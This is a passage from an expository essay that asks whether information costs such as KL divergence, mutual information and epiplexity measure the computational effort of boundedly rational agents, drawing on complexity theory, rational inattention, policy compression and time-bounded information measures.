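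Two programs can implement the same policy while using very different amounts of time and memory. For example, a short program can scramble a 20-bit string by repeating a simple mixing step a million times, which takes a lot of time but little memory. A lookup table for the same policy stores all 1,048,576 answers in about 2.6 megabytes and finds each one in a single step. Both programs have the same information cost because they implement the same policy. Filling the table takes about a trillion mixing steps, so it saves time only if the agent will use it often or someone else fills it. With 40-bit strings, the table would need 5.5 terabytes.

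In the third comparison, an agent has to factor one large number it already knows. The state isn't random, so the mutual information between state and action is zero, although finding the factors may take enormous work. KL divergence from a uniform prior over possible factors is not zero, but it doesn't measure the difficulty either. If the two prime factors are very close together, Fermat's method finds them quickly, whereas if they are far apart, the task may be infeasible. The divergence is the same in both cases if the prior is over numbers of the same length.

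Factoring a single number is also a problem for the algorithmic view. One short program just prints the right factors, and bounded optimality would select it at almost no computational cost. Halpern and Pass make the same observation about their prime-number game, where the best response to one particular number is a machine that outputs the answer without computing anything. The work is in finding that program, and neither theory counts it. The forum post concludes that only a whole policy, not a single action, can be boundedly rational. A program that has to factor any number it receives can't have every answer built in.

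### A one-bit answer can take any amount of time

Some of these examples depend on the unproven assumption that a problem is hard. The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, doesn't need that assumption.

For any time limit that a computer can calculate, such as 2^n steps for an input n bits long, we can ask whether a program answers "no" within the limit when given its own code. Suppose some program always answers this question correctly within the limit. If it answers "no" when given its own code, the correct answer is "yes", and if it answers "yes", the correct answer is "no". So no such program exists. A slower program can answer the question, however, by running the program it is asked about for the allowed number of steps and checking whether it answers "no".

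The answer is always yes or no, so it carries at most one bit, yet no program can always produce it within the time limit. The same question can be used to define a rule on n bits that is slow to compute. The rule copies the first n − 1 bits, treats them as the code of a program, and flips the last bit whenever the answer for that program is "yes". This rule is one-to-one, so it carries n bits, exactly as copying does, but computing it requires answering the question.

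These examples show that information cost is not proportional to running time across different tasks. They also show that more information doesn't always take more time, because copying a thousand bits is quicker than answering some one-bit questions. Information cost can still give a lower bound on running time, since a machine that reads one bit of the state per step has to run for at least as many steps as there are bits of mutual information. The examples also don't rule out using information cost to compare running times within one decision problem, where the prior and the utilities are fixed and only α varies. The theorem concerns an unlimited supply of questions. If the questions have a fixed maximum length, a large enough table can hold all the answers.

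Counting scrambles, comparing a table with a program, and the time hierarchy theorem require no unproved assumption, but the other examples do. It is only conjectured that the hard-to-reverse function is hard to reverse, and that factoring is hard, on ordinary computers. Camara's theorem for interchangeable goods depends on P ≠ NP, and his more general results depend on stronger conjectures. If one of these conjectures is false, the examples that rest on it fail, but the time hierarchy theorem still holds.

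### Why a Bayesian agent has nothing to compute

Mutual information is zero for the known number because the laws of probability require a Bayesian agent to be certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows from what it knows. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. A number's factors follow from the number and the rules of arithmetic, so a Bayesian agent that knows the number is already certain of its factors, and working them out provides no information in this sense. For the same reason, as the forum post remarks, an agent without computational limits never needs a computer.

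A related problem appears when an agent values advice. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret number worth $1 million, locked in a safe whose combination is 40 binary digits long. The agent learns nothing about the secret from the first 20 digits, so by the usual calculation those digits are worthless. But they reduce the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, so they are worth paying for. Halpern and Pass can give the digits a value because, in their model, the computation for each attempt reduces the agent's utility.

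Defenders of information costs could drop the assumption of logical omniscience and let the agent be uncertain about mathematics. Halpern and Pass describe a version of the prime-number game in which the player assigns a probability to "this number is prime." Finding out then has a positive information cost, but that cost can't exceed one bit for a yes-or-no question, however many steps the answer takes. Other researchers redefine information to include a time limit.

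### Who pays for choosing the program?

The main objection is that subtracting the cost of computation leads to an infinite regress. Ortega and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes U′(π) = U(π) − C(π), where U(π) is the utility of policy π and C(π) is the cost of evaluating it. Maximizing U′ is again an ordinary problem of perfect rationality, and usually a harder one than maximizing U. Evaluating U′ also has a cost, which the agent should subtract too, and so on without end. They conclude that no agent can fully account for the resources it uses to deliberate.

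Their alternative is the interrupted agent described earlier. It tries only to maximize U, but it runs out of resources at a moment it can't foresee and only appears to have weighed utility against cost.

Russell and Subramanian accept much of the complaint. They reject theories in which the agent finds the best sequence of computations for each decision, because this search takes time too. In their theory, a designer chooses the program before the agent starts, and the agent only runs it. Halpern and Pass likewise don't charge players for choosing a machine. They assume the players have enough experience to know how the machines behave, and they admit that charging for the choice of machine too would make it unclear what an optimal decision is.

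The regress counts against agents that optimize their own deliberation, whatever the unit of cost, so it doesn't favor information costs over running time. The argument applies equally if C(π) is a KL divergence. Interruption doesn't favor information costs either. Russell and Subramanian's agent with an uncertain deadline acts on its best advice so far when it is interrupted, and they measure its limits in seconds.

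The reply does depend on someone being able to find a good program. Russell and Subramanian's method for finding one for their simple agents takes time proportional to n²L, where n is the number of procedures and L is their total running time. They expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with richer sets of programs.

No engineer designed the human mind, so psychologists who make this reply appeal to evolution. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, quote Lieder and Griffiths, who hold that evolution has already found good decision mechanisms for most human decisions. Rich and colleagues treat finding such mechanisms as a computational problem. Given a set of situations, a score for each action in each situation, and a class of possible minds, the task is to find a mind in that class whose average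 score is high enough and which needs little enough computation to run. They prove that this is NP-hard for resource-rational minds, which trade off the quality of decisions against the computation needed to make them. A mind that exhaustively searches for the best action is easy to find, because one fixed program does this in every situation, but it is far too slow to run. If the mind must also be fast, the difficulty moves to evolution, which has to find it.

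Their proof concerns a process that must succeed in every possible environment. Evolution had to succeed only in the environments that occurred, and its success wasn't guaranteed. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world may be "friendly", meaning that it tends to present solvable tasks. Appealing to evolution stops the regress, since evolution doesn't deliberate, but it doesn't ensure that evolution produced the best program a brain could run.

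### Acting "as if"

Cognitive scientists often explain behavior by functions that no fast program can compute. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) distinguish five things that "as if" might mean and conclude that none of them lets such explanations avoid this problem. The same objection applies to defending information costs by saying that the agent never computes the optimal policy and only behaves as if it did.

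The phrase might mean that the brain produces the behavior by some physical process other than computation. Proponents compare this to a bird, which flies without solving aerodynamic equations. But van Rooij and colleagues point out that no known physical system solves NP-hard problems efficiently, and a bird's ability to fly is no reason to think that birds do. The phrase might also mean that the computation is unconscious, but if no fast algorithm exists, unconscious computation can't be fast either.

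Evolution or learning could not have avoided this difficulty by working out every answer in advance and storing it, as in a lookup table, because people can understand an unlimited number of new sentences and sort an unlimited variety of objects. The remaining possibilities are a rule of thumb and an approximation. If a rule of thumb gives different answers from the original function, the original no longer describes what the agent does, and the theory should state the function that the rule computes. An approximation with guaranteed accuracy is a more definite proposal, but some functions are as hard to approximate as to compute exactly.

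The objection also applies to free energy. Suppose an agent has to divide 100 people into two teams and receives a list of pairs who want to be apart. Each pair it separates is worth 1. Finding the best division is NP-hard. The agent has a uniform prior over the 2^100 assignments, and α is about 70. Any inferior assignment loses at least 1 in utility, which reduces its weight by a factor of at least exp(70), or about 2^101. All the inferior assignments together therefore weigh at most half as much as a single best one, so the agent finds a best division at least two times in three. The divergence from the prior can't exceed 100 bits, or 69.3 nats. Dividing by α gives an information cost of less than 1, the value of separating one pair.

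Under the theory, this agent is bounded and its information cost is very low. Yet if a fast program could act as it does for groups of every size, with α growing in proportion to the number of people, NP-hard problems would have fast randomized solutions, which most computer scientists doubt. The "as if" reading can't explain how a real agent would make these choices. That reading still works when some fast program produces the predicted choices, but a researcher has to study programs to establish that one does.

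In *How could a rational analysis model explain?*, Reijula suggests a more modest role for optimal models of this general kind. They can describe what an environment makes possible, while theories of mechanism explain how a mind works.

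## The case that information cost measures communication and memory only

A middle position, between the view that information measures any resource and the view that only programs have costs, is that information cost is a real cost of carrying information from the state of the world to the action, but doesn't measure the separate work of finding the right action. On this view, information cost is like the length of a message. A chess player who phones a move to a friend at the board can describe it in 12 bits, six for the square the piece leaves and six for the square it reaches. (Promoting a pawn takes up to two more.) The message is the same length whether the player thought for a second or an hour.

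### People as channels of limited capacity

Before Sims proposed rational inattention, economists explained slow reactions to news in other ways, such as by assuming that firms must pay to change their prices. Sims showed in 2003 that a limit on information can play much the same role in a model as such an adjustment cost. He later argued that the older explanations need elaborate assumptions to produce behavior that is both sluggish and erratic, whereas a limit on information produces both with fewer free parameters.

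The limit comes from Claude Shannon's information theory. A channel consists of the possible inputs, the possible outputs, and the probability of each output given each input. Its capacity is the largest mutual information it allows between input and output. Shannon proved that a sender can transmit at rates arbitrarily close to this capacity. The result applies to any message, such as music or a spreadsheet, and any channel, such as a wire or a messenger service. Sims saw this generality as the main attraction. If a person is a channel, an economist can work out how closely the person's actions could follow events without knowing what the channel is made of.

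In one of Sims's examples, a person divides their wealth between spending now and spending later, with logarithmic utility for both. With full information, the person should spend exactly half now. This calculation is trivial, and the model does not limit it. The limit applies to the person's information about their own wealth. Because they don't know it precisely, their spending follows it only loosely, and on average they save more than they spend. The hard calculation is finding the best way to be imprecise, and Sims did that for the person, numerically for some utility functions.

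Even costs that rise with the number of bits can rise by different amounts per bit. A financial firm pays for data lines, and its staff then have to turn the data into trades. Sims expected both costs to rise smoothly with the number of bits, but at quite different rates, because a fiber-optic cable can't replace the person who makes the decision. He excluded the cost of producing information, as in the drug company's clinical trial. His human cost includes mapping information into action, which could be read as including calculation. But Shannon's theorem is about whether a message gets through, so it doesn't justify measuring calculation in bits.

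According to Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) in *Rational Inattention: A Review*, mutual information measures effort only when effort is proportional to the number of symbols a person receives and those symbols encode the needed information as efficiently as possible. Perceptual tasks often break the second condition. For example, a person might see 100 balls in two colors on a screen and have to say which color is more common. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a correct answer carries one bit whether the split is 49 to 51 or 10 to 90, but the near-even split is much harder to judge. Mutual information would fit the task better if the person could ask someone who already knew the answer.

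The three economists also treat rational inattention as an "as-if model" that applies best to repeated decisions. A manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines to look at. A driver who sees the car in front burst a tire and spin is unlikely to pick out the most useful information in time. The model assumes that people have already found the best thing to attend to, through experience or evolution, and its information cost doesn't include the effort of finding it.

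### What the coding theorem guarantees

Rate-distortion theory is the branch of information theory that deals with descriptions that may contain errors. It gives the smallest number of bits per item (the rate) that keeps the average loss from errors (the distortion) within a limit. For an agent, the items are states S, the decoder turns descriptions into actions A, and the loss is the utility the agent forgoes. The smallest rate is

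R(D) = min I(S;A), over all policies with an average loss of at most D

where I(S;A) is the mutual information between states and actions. The theorem has two halves. An encoder that sees a long run of n independent states can describe them in about n × R(D) bits, well enough for a decoder to choose actions with an average loss of about D. No encoder can do it with fewer bits.

In the example with four equally likely states, the agent that was right 75 percent of the time had a mutual information of 0.79 bits, the minimum rate for that accuracy. An encoder can approach this rate only by handling many states together. In the textbook proof, the encoder and decoder share a codebook of possible action sequences, and the encoder searches it for one that suits the states it has seen. For 100 decisions at 0.79 bits each, the codebook has about 2^79 entries, or more than 10^23. Practical codes avoid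 such a large search but still need long blocks to get close to the minimum rate. The encoder also has to see the last state in a block before the decoder can act on the first. The rate measures only the number of bits in the description, and includes neither this delay nor the computation.

An agent that must act on each state as it arrives has to read more bits than the mutual information. Suppose it learns about the current state through yes-or-no answers, one bit each. In two decisions out of three, it reads the two bits that identify the state and takes the good action. In the third, it reads nothing and chooses at random. It is right with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/4) = 0.75 and takes each bad action with probability 1/12, so its policy is the one in the example. But it reads 1.33 bits per decision, 68 percent more than the mutual information. No method that handles states one at a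 time can produce this policy with fewer bits, because reading both bits raises accuracy by 0.375 per bit, and reading only enough to narrow down the state raises it by less per bit.

Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, points out that a controller takes in one observation and issues one action at every step, so it can't encode its observations in blocks. Fox offers two ways around this. A single observation may be rich enough to act as a block by itself, or a designer may be able to build a channel that suits the agent's observations so well that blocks are unnecessary. The second method is available to an engineer but not to a psychologist, who has to take the brain's channels as they are. Fox also suggests using limits on information as a proxy for limits on computation, but the coding results support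 using them only as a proxy for limits on storage and communication.

The theorem also assumes that states come from a fixed source and that the loss from each action in each state is fixed. Neither assumption holds when an agent's actions affect later states. Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, acknowledge that nobody knows whether the results of rate-distortion theory still apply in this case. They minimize information anyway, as a guiding principle, and find that doing so is computationally hard. Their algorithm can return a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall.

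### Policy compression

Psychologists have applied the channel idea to learned responses under the name policy compression. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, treat a policy as a channel that carries information about the state to the choice of action. Its policy complexity, the mutual information between states and actions, can't exceed the person's capacity. A person who would need more than that has to compress the policy, which means making it depend less on the state. The best compressed policy is

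P(a|s) ∝ P(a) exp(αU(s,a))

where U(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, and P(a) is how often the person takes action a across all states. This is the rule of the information-bounded agent, with the person's own overall habits as the prior.

Lai and Gershman had 200 people learn which of three keys to press for each of several images. In some sets, images shared a correct key. If two of three equally common images share a key, a person who always presses the right one has a policy complexity of 0.92 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if each image has its own key. People's choices were biased toward the keys they pressed most often, and more so when images shared keys. Models without a penalty for policy complexity didn't reproduce these patterns. The result supports information cost as a way to predict behavior, since it concerns which keys people chose.

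Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, connect bits with time by supposing that the brain represents each state by a codeword, a string of bits that leads down a branching tree to a response. If the brain reads the bits at a constant rate, average response time should rise linearly with policy complexity. A person who wants the most reward per second should then use a simpler policy when trials follow each other closely, because the time spent reading long codewords could go to more trials. Liu and colleagues found that a mental cost rising with the square of policy complexity fit people's behavior better than a proportional one, so even a communication cost need not be proportional to the number of bits.

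Liu and colleagues (and also *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* (2025)) cite Shannon for the claim that the minimum expected number of bits needed to send a signal without error equals the mutual information. For a single response, the mutual information is only a lower bound on that number. In the task with two correct keys, a codeword that tells them apart takes one whole bit, although the policy complexity is 0.92 bits. The gap is small here but was larger for the agent with four states.

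The formula also takes U(s,a) as given, which is a bigger omission. This is reasonable in a key-pressing task, because people learn the rewards by trial and error and then only have to recall them, but in chess most of the computation goes into working out the value of each move.

### Which kind of memory do the bits measure?

Lai and Gershman motivate the capacity limit partly by the brain's finite storage, but policy complexity doesn't measure how much memory a policy takes up. Suppose there are 2^20 (about a million) equally likely states, and the right action for each is picked at random from four options. A table of the right actions takes about 2.1 million bits, or 262 kilobytes, yet each action carries only about two bits of information about the state. Doubling the number of states doubles the size of the table but leaves the policy complexity unchanged. Copying a random string, by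 contrast, has a high policy complexity and needs no table.

Policy complexity sets a minimum size for the temporary memory of the current state. Suppose a person sees an image, looks away, and responds from memory. If that memory can take only M values, the response can carry at most log₂ M bits about the image. A policy with a complexity of I bits therefore needs a memory with at least 2^I possible values. This minimum applies to what the person remembers about the image, not to the long-term memory of which key to press for it.

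### The number of bits an agent has to read

A similar argument gives a bound on reading. **An agent whose actions carry I bits about the state must read at least I bits of it on average.** Let the agent read the state one bit at a time, in any order, and decide after each bit whether to continue. It may also use random numbers that have nothing to do with the state. Call the state S, the action A, the string of bits read B, its length T, and the random numbers R. Then

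I(S;A) ≤ I(S;B,R) = I(S;B|R) ≤ H(B|R) ≤ E[T]

The left-hand inequality holds because the agent chooses its action using only B and R, and processing them can't add information about the state. The equality holds because R alone carries no information about S. The right-hand inequality holds because the string can't carry more information than H(B|R), the entropy of B given R, which is the average uncertainty about which string the agent will read once R is known.

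The last inequality holds because the agent decides when to stop using only the bits it has already read. This means no complete string can be the beginning of a longer one, so the strings form a prefix-free code. The average length of such a code is never less than its entropy, so the expected number of bits read, E[T], is at least I(S;A).

This bound holds for every program that implements the policy and doesn't depend on unproved conjectures about hard problems. It also gives a lower bound on time, since a machine that reads w bits per step needs at least I/w steps on average. But the bound is weak. A chess move carries at most 14 bits, even with promotions, so the bound is less than one step for a processor that reads 64 bits per step, however well it plays.

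The bound applies to mutual information, not divergence from a fixed prior, which can be positive even for an agent that never observes the state.

Information cost doesn't give an upper bound on the time an agent uses or the number of bits it reads. Suppose an agent receives a million random bits and has to report whether the number of ones is even. The answer carries only one bit of information, but the agent has to read all million bits, because changing any one of them changes the answer. If it leaves one unread, it can only guess. This is consistent with the coding theorem, because someone who has already counted the ones needs only one bit to send the answer.

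| Task | Policy complexity | Bits the agent has to read | Stored rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 20 random bits | 20 bits | 20 | A very short program |
| Find the right one of four actions for a 20-bit state, with no pattern | About 2 bits | Close to 20 | A table of about 2.1 million bits |
| Report whether a million random bits contain an even number of ones | 1 bit | 1,000,000 | A very short program |

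The time hierarchy theorem shows that even yes-or-no questions can require arbitrarily long computation after the agent has read the input.

### Counting every channel

A policy can have zero measured information cost while relying on information that the measure doesn't count. In one of Fox and Tishby's examples, an agent earns a reward each time it moves from one of two states to the other, but it can't see which state it is in. It earns half the possible reward if it chooses its moves at random and all of it if it alternates between the two moves. The mutual information between observation and action is zero in both cases, because the observation never changes. Fox and Tishby consider it cheating to assign the alternating policy zero information cost, since the agent has to follow a clock, and they count one bit per step for following it.

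Sims found the same fault in several papers on finance. The investors in these papers' models had a limited capacity for information but could observe market prices without error. An exact price is a number with infinitely many digits, so observing it requires infinite capacity.

A modeler can repair both faults by adding the missing channel. Fox extends this to memory by treating the part that reads memory as another sensor and the part that writes it as another actuator, so each memory update has its own information cost. An agent that needed a thousand updates to work out one action could incur this cost a thousand times, which would bring the total closer to the work the agent does. But two programs with the same outward policy could then have different information costs, because they might update memory differently. Information cost was attractive because a researcher could calculate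 it without knowing how the agent works internally, and the repair gives up that advantage.

### A constraint that needs a theory of computation

Some neuroscientists measure the mental cost of a task by how much information a person needs to update their prior knowledge and perform the task well. This would explain why unfamiliar tasks and doing two things at once are mentally demanding. The limit on processing this information might lie in one part of the brain or in a capacity that many parts share. But the measure covers the size of the update and leaves out the steps a person takes to reach it.

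*Information is not enough*, a talk at a 2022 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argued that information is a resource or a constraint and can't serve by itself as a computational theory of intelligence. Shannon's theory reshaped psychology and neuroscience after 1948, but new ideas based on it then became rare, and the talk gave this limitation as the reason. It credited the later revival to two additions. One was expected utility, which combines with information theory to give rate-distortion theory, in which some errors matter more than others. The other was principled methods of approximation, for computing answers that are good enough. The talk proposed keeping all three together, so information cost would remain in the theory as a limit on the agent, alongside a separate account of how the agent computes.

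## The case for measuring information relative to a computing budget

Some computer scientists agree that Shannon's bits don't measure how hard a calculation is, but they would change the measure of information instead of abandoning it. Under their proposals, the information in a message depends on how much computing its reader can do. An encrypted letter, for example, contains far less information for a reader without the key than for one who has it.

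### Output that looks random to a fast reader

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from coin flips. A test is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Ordinary software relies on such programs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how JAX, a library for numerical computing, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

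Suppose a cryptographic generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because there are only 2^256 possible seeds. The output's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it, is also small, since a short program can contain the generator's code and the seed. Neither measure accounts for the time a reader would need to find the seed. With unlimited time, a reader could try every seed until one reproduced the first few hundred bits, and then predict the rest. But no real computer could try all of the roughly 10^77 seeds, so in practice a reader can't distinguish the output from a million coin flips.

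Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist, which are quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) lists the existence of secure cryptography among the unresolved questions of computer science. The examples below that use a generator therefore depend on the conjecture that one-way functions exist.

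### Adding the logarithm of running time

Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds running time to program length:

Kt(x) = min ( |p| + log₂ t ), over all programs p that print x within t steps

Here |p| is the length of the program in bits. Doubling the running time adds only one bit, and Levin's universal search explains why a logarithm is appropriate. The search runs all programs side by side and gives each one a share of the total time proportional to 2^−|p|. A program that needs t steps finishes once the whole search has taken about 2^|p| × t steps, so Kt is roughly the logarithm of the time the search needs to produce x. The search also makes Kt computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, as *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) points out.

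Ortega and colleagues derived their information cost as the logarithm of the expected number of draws. Kt has the same form, but the searcher tries programs instead of actions, and the measure includes each program's running time, so Kt doesn't need their assumption that every evaluation takes equally long.

Kt also fixes how running time is weighted against program length, and that weighting may not suit the agent. In the earlier example of scrambling 20-bit strings, the short program's million steps add only about 20 bits to its score, whereas the lookup table is about 21 million bits long. The table would have the lower Kt only if the short program took more than about 2^20,000,000 steps, but an agent that had to answer within a millisecond might well need the table.

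The generator's output also has a low Kt, because Kt is a minimum over all programs, including the one with the right seed built in, even though the reader doesn't know which program that is. If that program prints the output in 30 million steps, the time adds about 25 bits to the length of the code and seed.

Program length has been more useful for ranking tasks by difficulty. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, calls a task easy if many simple policies earn high rewards in it, and estimates a policy's simplicity by compressing its program. This estimate ignores running time. Hernández-Orallo also reports earlier work in which a variant of Kt, which does include running time, accurately captured how hard people found one kind of puzzle, the series problems in IQ tests.

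### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the reader instead. The researcher first chooses a set V of predictors that the reader can run, such as all linear models or all programs that finish within a second. Each predictor f turns an observation x into probabilities for an unknown y, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. The V-entropy is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V achieves:

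H_V(Y|X) = min E[ −log₂ f(y|x) ], over all f in V

The usable information is the reduction in loss from seeing X:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals the mutual information.

Suppose a reader sees the first 600 bits of the generator's output and has to predict the next one. Only one seed is likely to fit all 600 bits, so those bits almost completely determine the next one, and their mutual information with it is about 1 bit. But a fast predictor can do no better than guess, so the usable information is about zero. If someone with enormous computing power works out the seed from the 600 bits and gives the reader the seed instead, the reader can run the generator and predict the next bit correctly.

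| What the reader sees | Mutual information with the next bit | Usable information for fast predictors |
|---|---|---|
| The first 600 bits of output | About 1 bit | About 0 bits |
| The seed, worked out from those bits | About 1 bit | About 1 bit |

The data processing inequality is a theorem that no processing of X can raise its mutual information with Y. Processing can raise usable information, however, and Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use, so the inequality still holds.

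The earlier task of reporting whether a million random bits contain an even number of ones shows the same thing without relying on a conjecture. If V contains only predictors that read at most 999,999 of the bits, the usable information is zero. It rises to 1 bit if someone counts the ones first and gives the predictors the answer.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate when the data have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information. For typical sets of predictors, this bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

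Finzi and colleagues object that V limits the time to run a predictor but not the time to find it. Finding the best predictor in V might require unlimited data or computing.

### Separating structure from noise

Finzi and colleagues want to measure how much a limited observer can learn from data, as well as how much remains unpredictable. They consider programs that assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the program P\* that gives the shortest total description:

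P\* minimizes |P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ], over all programs P that run within T

The length of P\* is the **epiplexity** of the data, which measures the structure the observer can extract. The average of log₂ 1/P\*(X) is the **time-bounded entropy**, which measures what still looks like noise. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the program that describes them only has to assign every string the same probability.

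Under the definition, the generator's output counts the same as coin flips. The definition requires one program for all possible seeds, so the program can't have the right seed built in. The table is based on the assumption that a 256-bit seed is long enough that no fast test can distinguish the generator's output from coin flips.

| Measure | Value for a million bits from a 256-bit seed |
|---|---|
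| Shannon entropy | At most 256 bits |
| Kolmogorov complexity | At most 256 bits plus the generator's code |
| Kt | The same, plus about 25 bits for running time |
| Time-bounded entropy | About 1,000,000 bits |
| Epiplexity | A small constant |

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate these quantities by training neural networks. One method measures how much worse the network predicts each new item during training than the finished network does, then adds up the differences. The total is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 4 bits per item to 2 over a million items, the estimated epiplexity is a million bits. Describing another million items with the finished network takes 2 million bits, which is the estimated time-bounded entropy.

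They concede that this method is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which need not give an upper bound, and it relies on an identity that fails under time limits. A slower method trains a student network on data from a teacher network and encodes each training step in about as many bits as the KL divergence between the two networks. The area method usually gives a figure several times larger than the slower method does, but both rank datasets by structure in mostly the same order.

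In one experiment, networks received a row of 64 cells from a cellular automaton and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Each cell is 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets its next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors. Rule 15 produced repetitive patterns with little structure or noise, rule 30 produced almost pure noise, and rule 54 produced some noise and a lot of structure. The three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps, so neither the length of a rule nor the computation needed to run it determines how much an observer can learn.

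Finzi and colleagues compared information with computing more directly in another experiment. They applied rule 30 four times to a row of 32 cells and hid between zero and five of the starting cells from the network. The final loss equaled the number of hidden bits, as expected, but the computing needed to reach it grew exponentially with that number. The network behaved as if it tried every possible setting of the hidden cells. This matches Ortega and colleagues' search model, in which information grows with the logarithm of computing, and is evidence against the two being proportional.

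The theory guarantees much less structure than the experiments find. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. For a million bits, that lower bound is a constant times about 20. The larger figures for real data rely on experimental estimates.

### From extracting information to choosing actions

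These measures describe what a limited observer can get from data. The obvious way to apply them to an agent, replacing mutual information in the free-energy formula with usable information, would penalize an easy action more than a nearly impossible one. Suppose one agent sees 600 bits of a generator's output and repeats the last one, while another works out the seed and outputs the next one. The mutual information between what each agent sees and what it does is about 1 bit, but the usable information is 1 bit for the first agent and about zero for the second.

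The gap between mutual and usable information correctly ranks the hard action above the easy one, at 1 bit versus zero. But, like mutual information, it can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer. A researcher could find the required time by raising the time limit until the usable information jumped from zero to 1 bit, but the result would be a number of seconds, and measuring information in bits would add nothing to it.

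V-entropy is closer to the algorithmic view than its name suggests. It is the score of the best permitted predictor in a forecasting game. If V is the set of programs the machine can run, that predictor is bounded-optimal in Russell and Subramanian's sense. For an agent with a goal other than accurate forecasting, a researcher would replace the forecasting loss with the agent's own utility. The budget would then limit which policies the agent could use, so no separate penalty on information would be needed.

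Kt could serve as a penalty if an agent maximized expected utility minus some multiple of the sum of its program's length and the logarithm of the program's running time. This would be a special case of Halpern and Pass's games, in which the complexity of a player's machine reduces the player's utility. The penalty would be hard to use. Goldberg and colleagues note that if one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can always decide whether a string has a short program that runs within a given time. KL divergence, by comparison, is easy to calculate from two lists of probabilities.

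Under budgeted measures, costs also no longer add up across the stages of a decision, which is the property that singled out KL divergence. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a one-to-one function that is infeasible to reverse, predicting the input and then the output leaves less time-bounded entropy than predicting the output and then the input. Shannon entropy is the same in either order. They found a similar difference in records of chess games, where networks given the final board before the moves had more noise left over and learned more structure than networks given the moves first, although the difference vanished at small computing budgets. Losing additivity makes the measures more realistic, because real computation depends on the order of the steps. But the uniqueness proof for KL no longer applies, and nothing equally simple replaces the exponential choice rule.

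Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, apply epiplexity to agents, using it to measure how much environmental structure an agent has stored in its internal state. They divide this amount by the energy the agent uses, which gives a measure of learning efficiency in bits per joule. They treat energy as a separate quantity and don't use bits as a proxy for it.

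### The machine, the time limit and the class of models

A researcher who uses a budgeted measure has to specify a machine. Changing the programming language changes program length by a fixed amount. That amount might be hundreds of bits, though this hardly matters for a string of a million bits. Simulating one machine on another can also multiply the running time t by a factor of about log t, which *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) treats as inessential. For a million-step program, this adds roughly four bits to Kt. Either change would be much larger than the divergence in the four-action example, which was 0.79 bits.

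The time limit can matter even more. In an experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues had networks predict a row 64 steps ahead. Below a certain computing budget, the best networks predicted the final row directly and learned more and more about the patterns that move and collide along the row. Above it, networks that wrote out 16 successive rows, four steps apart, gave a shorter total description, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. These networks had probably learned to apply the simple rule step by step. The same task can therefore appear complicated or simple depending on the budget. Theorems about "fast" programs don't settle where to put the limit, because a program qualifies as fast if its running time is bounded by any fixed power of the input length. A researcher studying an unfamiliar agent would have to infer its limit from its behavior.

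Measuring information this way also requires choosing a class of models. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) stresses that usable information depends on the predictor's expressiveness and built-in biases, so data that are useless to a linear model may be very informative to a neural network. Epiplexity is estimated by searching only certain networks and training methods. Finzi and colleagues accept that, with vastly more computing, much shorter programs might describe natural data, perhaps by simulating the physics that produced them.

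The researcher also has to decide what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a risk model that learns about market crises from a simulator's output. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of that output can fall sharply, although the output hasn't changed. The code plays much the same role as the prior does in the KL formula.

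## Does divergence from the prior track the time spent searching?

In their search argument, Ortega and colleagues assume a particular machine that draws candidates at random from its prior and checks each with a fixed amount of computation. We can therefore measure computational cost on that machine by counting the draws a policy needs, and compare that count with the policy's divergence from the prior.

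### Draws and nats in the four-action problem

With exp(α) = 9, the rejection sampler needs three draws on average, and the KL divergence makes up half of the logarithm of that number. The rest has a simple form, whatever the utilities are. If N is the number of draws, U\* the highest utility available and E[U] the agent's expected utility, then

log E[N] = D(P‖Q) + α(U\* − E[U])

The last term is α times the utility the agent still forgoes, or 2.197 × 0.25 = 0.549 here. To get the search effort from the divergence, we have to add this term and take the exponential of the sum.

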